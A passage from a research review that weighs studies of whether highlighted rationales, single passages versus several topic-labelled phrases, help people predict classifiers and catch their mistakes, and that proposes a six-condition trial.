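With ECO-Concept's explanations, people made 91% fewer errors on beer reviews and 54% fewer on news. These gains are large, but the ranking of the methods is less certain. Each score with an explanation comes from about 60 answers, so ECO-Concept beat COCKATIEL by one answer on beer reviews and two on news. Dividing the 24 people among the eight combinations of method and type of text gives three per combination, so each score may depend on three readers.

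Sun and colleagues chose texts on which every model was right 80% to 90% of the time, so a reader who knew the correct labels but nothing about the model would match its output at most 90% of the time. On the beer texts, readers who saw ECO-Concept's explanations matched it 98.3% of the time, so they must have predicted most of its mistakes. On news, they matched it 86.7% of the time, which a reader who knew only the correct labels could also achieve. The news explanations may have helped people sort the articles correctly without teaching them where the model goes wrong.

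But the explanations' format may have made the task too easy. To help non-experts, Sun and colleagues displayed how much each concept contributed to each possible label. A reader could find the model's answer by comparing these contributions, without reading the highlighted words. A control group that saw only the contributions would show how much the words added. Participants also saw each text again with the explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading.

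Readers' confidence did not rise with their accuracy. On beer reviews, people were most confident and least accurate without any explanation. ECO-Concept's explanations removed most of their errors but slightly lowered their confidence. Confidence fell further with the other methods, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that those explanations confused people. Readers may instead have become less sure when the explanation contradicted their own reading of the review, which is sensible if the model has made a mistake. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of what a reader understood.

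This experiment comes closest, of the human experiments described here, to testing a set of phrases, because readers saw several concepts and their contributions together. However, ECO-Concept highlights scattered words more often than phrases. All four methods also explain a label with several concepts, so the experiment didn't test whether several concepts help readers more than a single passage.

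### How much readers need, and how much they can handle

If several phrases help, it may be because they contain more words. Shen and colleagues measured the effect of length with LimitedInk, a model that selects a set share of a text. They took 100 film reviews that the model had labelled correctly and extracted rationales covering 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each. For comparison, they made random selections with the same number of words and about the same number of separate pieces. Readers guessed whether the full review was positive or negative.

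Shen and colleagues divided their workers into ten groups and assigned each group a different version of each review. Nobody saw the same review twice, so readers could not learn its label by seeing different parts of it. Rows of dots of random length replaced the hidden words, so readers could not tell how long the review was. In all, 110 people completed 1,169 sets of five reviews.

When shown a tenth of the text, readers were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% of the time with random words. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference at this point, but their test compares which labels readers chose, not how often they were right. Each version received roughly 580 answers, so chance could easily produce a two-point gap. The result shows that the shortest rationales didn't help readers, but not that they did harm.

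Longer rationales did help. The table gives the readers' F1 scores for recognising negative reviews:

| Share of text shown | Model's rationale | Random words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The benefit levelled off at about 40% of the text, which is more than most earlier models had selected from these reviews. These results suggest that models that select several very short phrases may show readers too little text. ConRAT's five-word phrases together cover at most 14% of an average beer review, close to the length at which readers in Shen and colleagues' study gained nothing. But the percentages may not carry over directly, because beer reviews differ from film reviews and ConRAT spreads its phrases over several topics, which might make a few words more informative.

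The study also can't show whether readers prefer their words in one piece or several, because Shen and colleagues never varied the number of pieces while keeping the number of words fixed. The model's rationales and the random selections had about the same number of pieces, which makes the comparison between them fair. The study used only film reviews that the model had labelled correctly, so a reader could do well by judging the review without understanding the model.

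More text and more ideas can burden a reader in different ways. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the two separately in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote rules by hand that looked like the output of a machine-learning system, and told participants that the rules described what food or medicine suited various aliens. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants had no prior knowledge of what suited the aliens, so they had to rely on the explanation.

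Some explanations also introduced new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that several rules used. For example, an explanation might define "bad day" as "rainy and grumpy" and then refer to "bad day" in later rules. Other versions spelled out the combination each time instead of naming it. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a proposed one, or decided whether changing one condition would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions. The table shows how much time each change added to a correct answer:

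| Change to the explanation | Medicine | Food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

The number of concepts and the way the explanation presented them had statistically significant effects on how long people took, for both food and medicine. The explanation's length had a significant effect for only one of these topics, and repetition had no significant effect for either. People also rated explanations with more concepts as harder to use. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy before speed and so took longer instead of making more mistakes.

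A highlighted phrase is probably easier to use than one of these concepts, because it consists of ordinary words from the review and a label such as "taste" needs no definition. Lage and colleagues also wrote their questions so that readers had to use every concept, whereas someone reading about a beer can skip the phrase about its foam. Six seconds per concept is therefore probably too high an estimate for ConRAT's phrases. It may be more accurate for EDUCE, whose numbered concepts readers have to interpret themselves.

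The experiment also suggests that adding a sixth phrase may slow a reader more than making the existing five slightly longer, since new ideas added more time than new lines did. Naming the concepts slowed people down, contrary to what Lage and colleagues had expected. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan. If so, it may be better to label phrases where they occur in the text than in a separate key. But the experiment used rules rather than highlighted text, so both suggestions would need testing with real phrases.

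### Language models as simulated readers

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of the reader. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests concept-based explanations this way. The language model first receives a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each label. It then receives 20 texts with a classifier's labels, sometimes with the concepts behind each label. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, which come without explanations.

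Leaving out the explanation at the end prevents it from giving away the answer, as the contributions could in the ECO-Concept experiment. The reader has to learn something general about the classifier from the earlier examples and apply it to new texts. The classifier labelled half of the 40 texts wrongly, so someone who always gives the correct label scores only about 50%. To score higher, the reader has to predict some of the classifier's mistakes.

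More than 23,000 such tests with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7, far less than a human study of that size would. The classifiers sorted film reviews, tweets and short biographies, and the explanations described each concept either by the words that activated it most or by a short label. For example, the words for one concept in the biographies were "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". Lists of words worked better than labels. The methods for finding concepts ranked similarly with GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, and explanations from the weakest methods were often worse than no explanation.

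The explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini knew the label names, seemingly because it sorted the texts itself and ignored the concepts. Poché and colleagues therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", and the explanations then clearly helped. They acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues later repeated the tests in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), using four open models of up to 15 billion parameters. They added two other kinds of explanation, scores for individual words and free-text reasons. With Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Phi-4, concept explanations generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points. With Llama 3.1, the weakest of the four, every kind of explanation lowered the average score.

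Much of the simulators' success did not depend on the phrases. Given only the task and the names of the labels, they scored above 70% on several datasets. Always choosing the correct label would score about 50%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Some texts may mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way.

On film reviews, the simulators clearly took the shortcut of labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels. Given only the task and the label names, they gave the correct label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on only about half of the texts, as expected if they ignored it. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier did not help and generally lowered their scores.

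Good and bad explanations could get the same score. In one test, a classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described an important concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" to describe a concept that counted against the label "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 71.2%, although the first description is far more informative.

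Hiding the label names creates a different problem. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that uses the name of the predicted label as its concept, so it explains "surgeon" with "surgeon". The reader learns nothing from this about how the classifier works. The explanation scored almost the same as no explanation when the label names were visible, but 2.2 points higher than the best real method when they were hidden, because it revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". A high score in ConSim's anonymous tests can therefore mean that an explanation helps readers decode the labels rather than understand the classifier.

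The simulators may have made some use of the explanations even though the gains were small. The gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance in short comments, where the simulators couldn't rely as much on their own judgement. The simulators were also small models by current standards and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. Poché and colleagues recommend difficult or unfamiliar tasks, extra texts that the classifier gets wrong, several different simulators, and a deliberately uninformative explanation for comparison.

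The same precautions would improve experiments with people. Human readers can also judge a beer review for themselves, and they got 80.8% of the labels right in the ECO-Concept experiment before seeing any explanation. Researchers could use simulated readers to choose texts and questions before a human study. But a language model doesn't get tired or skip a phrase, so researchers would learn little from its answers about how much effort a person needs to read several phrases.

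### The missing comparison

No experiment found so far has compared one passage with several labelled phrases while keeping the model and the number of highlighted words the same. In the invented beer review, for example, a ten-word explanation could be the single passage "The taste is thin and sour, with a stale finish" or three labelled phrases: "beautiful deep amber" (look), "thin and sour" (taste) and "not buy it again" (verdict).

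Readers of either version would probably guess that the model's label was negative. Only those who saw the three phrases would know that the model had also selected praise for the look, and only those who saw the passage would know about the stale finish. A study could therefore favour either version through its choice of questions. To avoid this, it would have to ask what the label was, which topics counted for and against it, and what would happen if one of them changed. Lage and colleagues' participants took longer to answer questions about changes than to make simple predictions, so differences between the two versions might appear first in answers to those questions.

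Keeping the model the same is harder than keeping the number of words the same. If a model classified a text using three separate phrases, a single passage would not show what it used. One solution is to show the same phrases in both versions, run together without labels in one and separated with a label on each in the other. That would measure the benefit of separating and labelling the phrases, but neither version would be a natural passage.

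Another solution is to train the same design twice, for example ConRAT with one 25-word phrase and then with five five-word phrases, and to use only reviews that both versions label the same way. Readers would see the words each model actually used. Antognini and Faltings' results for electronics reviews suggest that this is feasible, since versions with one and two concepts were almost equally accurate. But the two models might have reached the same label for different reasons, so a difference between the groups of readers could come from the choice of words as well as from their arrangement.

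Either study would need far more answers than the ECO-Concept experiment collected. Suppose readers predict the model's label correctly 80% of the time from one passage and 85% of the time from several phrases. Researchers would need about 900 independent answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Each of ECO-Concept's scores was based on about 60 answers.

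## Studies of whether such explanations improve decisions

A person can learn to predict a classifier's output without making better decisions. In the forward simulatability tests, the correct answer was whatever label the model gave, even when that label was wrong. Someone who has to decide whether a post breaks the rules needs the true label.

### Reliance and over-reliance

Reliance is how much people act on a model's output. Over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The usual goal is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone.

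Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right, while a person working alone gets 78 right. The person then sees the classifier's labels and makes the final decisions. With only two labels, the person corrects every wrong label they reject.

| How the person decides | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
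| Accepts every label | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Sees labels only | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Sees labels and highlights | 77 | 9 | 86 |

The last two rows both show complementary performance. With the highlights, the person accepts five correct labels they would otherwise have rejected, but also accepts five more of the model's mistakes, so a study that reported only the total would find no effect.

Whether this tradeoff improves decisions depends on how often the model is right. At the same rates of acceptance and rejection, a person using a model with 95 right labels would make 89 correct decisions without highlights and 94 with them. The highlights would help, but accepting every label would give 95 correct decisions.

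Over-reliance is also hard to measure. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* that someone who agrees with a wrong label may have reached the same wrong answer independently. Researchers can address this by asking participants for an answer before showing the label, then counting how often they correct a wrong answer after seeing a right label and how often they keep a right answer after seeing a wrong one.

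People and AI together don't usually outperform the better of the two alone. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a recent meta-analysis in which they did worse on average. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* gives an example from research on fake reviews, where people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a similar pattern among radiologists. These results concern AI advice in general, so they don't show what highlighted phrases add to it.

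### Showing the evidence for both labels

The closest test of evidence on both sides used beer reviews. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had mostly used models far more accurate than their participants, which left people little to contribute. They therefore chose 50 clear-cut reviews on which their model was right 84% of the time, close to people's accuracy without help. About 100 people in each condition labelled all 50 reviews. They learned after each one whether they had been right and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

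People working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's label and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either they or the model alone. Adding highlights of the evidence for the predicted label (88%) or for both labels made no significant difference. The overall result was the same for book reviews and for questions from a law school admission test, although the explanations for the test questions were short written arguments.

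On the beer reviews, highlights for the predicted label made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a pilot study, this effect was weaker when people also saw the evidence for the other label. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried showing highlights for both labels only when the model's confidence was below 89.2%, which covered half the reviews and seven of the model's eight mistakes. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because the highlights made them doubt the label without helping them find the right one.

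This experiment compares highlighting phrases for one label with highlighting them for two, so it does not test one phrase against several. The highlights came from LIME, a post-hoc method, which usually marked several short phrases for each label and did not sort them by topic. In another version, one of the researchers picked a single short phrase for each label by hand. Accuracy did not differ significantly, although 53% of participants found the hand-picked phrases useful, compared with 38% for the automatic ones. But the two sets of phrases probably differed in quality as well as number.

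*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a similar trade-off when people used written arguments to check facts. They relied less on a language model's mistakes when they saw its arguments for and against a claim instead of a one-sided explanation. But when the one-sided explanation was right, they were correct 87% of the time with it and 73% of the time with both arguments.

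### Choosing a task where help is possible

Beer reviews may be too easy a test to show what explanations can do. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue that a test task should have a real use and realistic texts, and that people should either need noticeable effort to do it or do it badly. The model should be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it can work alone. They also prefer tasks where a mistake could do harm. By their estimate, texts averaging up to 272 words, about a minute's reading, take little effort, and the beer reviews are shorter than that.

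They checked 53 datasets used to study explanations. Only 17 were suitable for studying reliance, and they recommended four, which cover medical evidence, scientific claims, contracts and Indian legal documents.

For their own study, they chose contracts. People with a background in law or administration had seven minutes to judge whether a claim agreed with a confidentiality agreement, contradicted it or went beyond it. They could look at the model's answer and confidence after a delay, and some then saw highlighted words before giving a final answer. The table compares two groups who both learned afterwards whether they had been right:

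| | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without highlights | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| With highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |

The pattern resembles the one for beer reviews, but the percentages in the second column are very uncertain. The study collected about 220 answers per condition, and the model was wrong on roughly one claim in nine, so each of those percentages is probably based on about 25 answers. A difference of three answers would account for most of the drop. In every condition, people with the model's help scored at least 9.6 F1 points below the model alone.

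A second study used only claims the model had misclassified, and participants knew the model was probably wrong. Some still found the highlights useful for locating the relevant clause. A model can select the right phrase and still assign the wrong label, so a sensible-looking phrase is weak evidence that the label is right.

That study's answer key also contained errors. One of the researchers re-examined 29 of these cases and changed the correct answer for 11. With the corrected key, participants' F1 score on the 29 cases rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. Researchers who collect a model's apparent mistakes can therefore end up with many cases where the key is wrong, and count correct judgements as errors.

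Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest that people might do better to review only the cases a second model flags as doubtful. They estimate that reviewing would take 14 hours instead of 123 if that model could find every mistake. Their best model found only 30% of the mistakes, and giving the models highlights made them worse at finding mistakes.

### Faster decisions and missed mistakes

More recent experiments have tested selected evidence in checking and moderation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs that a search method had picked, and a third had a language model's explanation. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its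 averages:

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with the AI explanation missed far more mistakes. The paragraphs saved time without this problem, perhaps because they left the judgement to the reader. The paragraphs worked less well for facts that summarised several parts of an article, where they could omit something important. A text classifier's phrases could have the same weakness when the reasons for a label are spread through a long document.

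Readers may also check less once they have an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two documents they could open. Some people also received an explanation that quoted or summarised the documents. These explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts. But 83% of people without such an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. If highlights have the same effect, readers might miss a sentence that the model also missed.

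Highlights can make this problem worse. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. They then asked 63 students to judge whether the answers were correct, with a limit of two minutes each. Students who saw the highlights took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 for those who saw the same answers without them. They judged correct answers more accurately (84% against 79%) but wrong answers much less accurately (55% against 72%). At these rates, highlights would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time.

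The most favourable result for labelled phrases comes from a study of professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with coloured phrases labelled by role, such as the target of the abuse or a dehumanising comparison. Another third came with the relevant policy rule, and the rest had no explanation.

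The labelled phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. The policy rule saved no time. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with the phrases and three became slower, but all three had started with the phrases and may still have been getting used to the posts. Afterwards, 84% said they preferred the labelled phrases.

The phrases in this study came mostly from human annotators, and the model was simulated. It was wrong on only 20% of posts. Half of these were harmless posts flagged as violations, and the other half were real violations with wrong explanations. The best model at the time had an F1 of only 53% on this task. The study shows that experts can use good labelled phrases quickly, but not whether one phrase would have worked as well or whether a model's own phrases would help experts notice its mistakes.

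### Correcting one topic at a time

Separate phrases could also let a reader who disagrees with one reason correct it and leave the others alone, which is hard to do with a single passage. Researchers who study recommender systems call this critiquing.

*Interacting with Explanations through Critiquing* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2020) presents such a system, T-RECS, for beers and hotels. The Multi-Target Masker first extracts passages about each topic from users' past reviews. T-RECS uses these passages to learn a vector z that represents a user and an item together. From z, it predicts a rating and keyphrases such as "bitter" or "creamy", and writes a new justification.

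If the user removes "bitter", the system looks for a new z that no longer predicts that keyphrase. At each step t it computes the gradient g of the keyphrase error and updates

z ← z − ζᵗ⁻¹ g / ‖g‖

where ζ is slightly below 1, so the steps gradually shrink. It stops when the predicted keyphrases are close enough to the corrected list, or after 50 steps. The new z then gives a new rating and justification, and the user can make another correction.

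Before testing the corrections, Antognini and colleagues asked crowd workers which extracted justifications for a review were the most and least convincing. The alternatives to the Masker's passages came from an older method that splits a review into clauses and keeps the suitable ones. The table shows the results for beer reviews, where the score is the share of "most convincing" votes minus the share of "least convincing" votes:

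| Justifications shown | Most convincing | Least convincing | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One clause | 2% | 95% | −0.93 |
| All suitable clauses | 23% | 3% | 0.20 |
| Passages from the Masker | 75% | 2% | 0.73 |

The first two rows use the same extraction method, so this is some evidence that people prefer several reasons to one. But the single clause was also shorter, and it could be as uninformative as "easy to drink". The workers judged only how convincing the text was, and in the experiments on decisions, convincing explanations often made people accept mistakes.

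In another evaluation, workers compared the quality of justifications from T-RECS and three other systems. T-RECS had the highest overall score for both beers (0.49, against 0.22 for the next best) and hotels (0.55, against 0.30). The evaluation did not test whether correcting the justifications is useful.

The corrections were tested only in simulations, without real users. In one, removing a keyphrase lowered the ranking of items associated with it, as intended. In another, simulated users corrected the keyphrases up to five times to match an item they liked, and the system's predictions of their preferences improved until about the fourth correction. Real users might give up sooner, change their minds or remove the wrong keyphrase.

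Recommendation also differs from classification because users are the best authority on their own preferences, such as whether they care about bitterness, while a text classifier's label can be right or wrong whatever its user prefers. Suppose a ConRAT-like model gives a beer's look a contribution of +0.8, its taste −0.5 and its finish −0.6. The total is −0.3, so the label is negative. Removing the complaint about the finish changes the total to +0.3 and makes the label positive. This corrects the label if the complaint refers to another beer, but makes a correct label wrong if the complaint is about this beer.

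A correction may also have less effect than the user expects. In CLARITY, changing one concept usually left the prediction almost unchanged because the other concepts carried the same information. In ConRAT, removing a phrase changes the sum, but the generator takes the whole review as input, so the removed phrase may have influenced which other phrases it selected.

### Would separate phrases help or mislead?

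Separate phrases may help because they divide a judgement into parts small enough to check. A reader can ask whether "thin and sour" really counts against the beer, whether the model gave it too much weight, and whether an important topic is missing. Evidence against the label can appear next to evidence for it. The moderators' results suggest that people can use such labelled parts quickly.

The argument against showing several phrases is that each extra one takes time to read and can make a wrong label look well supported. Experiments with beer reviews, contracts and language models' answers all suggest the second risk is real, although the contract result is uncertain and none of the three experiments varied the number of phrases.

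The disagreement is about whether separate phrases help people tell right labels from wrong ones. An explanation that makes people more accepting or more suspicious of every label only exchanges one kind of error for another. The fact-checking results suggest that showing opposing evidence might have only this effect. Separate phrases would have to help people recognize which labels are wrong, for example by showing that the model had counted a compliment as a complaint.

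### A trial that could decide

A useful trial would give everyone the full text, the model's label and its confidence, then randomly assign them to one of six conditions:

| Condition | What people also receive |
| --- | --- |
| Label only | Nothing |
| One passage | A single highlighted passage |
| Separate phrases | Several highlighted phrases with topic names |
| Phrases with contributions | The same phrases, with how far each counted for or against the label |
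| Editable phrases | The same phrases and contributions, with a way to remove a phrase and recompute the label |
| Decoy phrases | Phrases on the same topics that played no part in the prediction |

Each condition would highlight the same number of words. The decoys would test whether highlights persuade people without informing them about the model. That would be the case if people accepted labels just as readily with decoys as with real phrases.

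The trial would need at least two tasks. Beer reviews would allow comparison with earlier work, but results on a harder task should count for more. The Indian legal documents that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend would be a good choice for the harder task, with law graduates as participants, because legal decisions often rest on several grounds. Researchers would first have to train a model like ConRAT on these documents and check that its phrases made sense.

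The model's mistakes need the most care when designing a trial. If only one label in ten were wrong, the trial would collect too few answers about mistakes, but if half were wrong, participants would soon stop trusting the model. A rate of 25% might be a reasonable compromise, and researchers could then reweight the results to match the error rate in real use. Experts should confirm that each apparent mistake is real. Researchers should also distinguish mistakes that the phrases could reveal, such as a misread complaint, from those where the deciding sentence is outside every phrase. Showing several phrases might help people notice the first kind but distract them from the second.

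Asking for an answer before showing the label would measure over-reliance more accurately, but people would have to read the whole text first, which would hide any time saved. The trial could use this procedure for half of each person's documents and show the label immediately for the rest.

The main outcomes would be the share of correct labels that people accept, the share of wrong labels they reject, and the time they take. In the editable condition, researchers would also count how many removals corrected a wrong label and how many made a correct label wrong. Confidence and preference would be secondary, since people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them.

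If people caught 50% of the mistakes with one passage and 60% with separate phrases, a study would need about 390 independent answers to wrong labels in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person saw ten wrong labels and each person's answers were slightly correlated (0.1), the study would need about 75 people per condition, or 450 in all for each task.

If separate phrases helped people catch more mistakes without rejecting more correct labels, and took little extra time, that would be good evidence for using them. If people accepted more labels, right and wrong alike, the phrases would mainly be making the labels seem more credible. If accuracy stayed the same but reading time rose, a single passage would be better for that task, unless being able to correct individual reasons justified the extra time.
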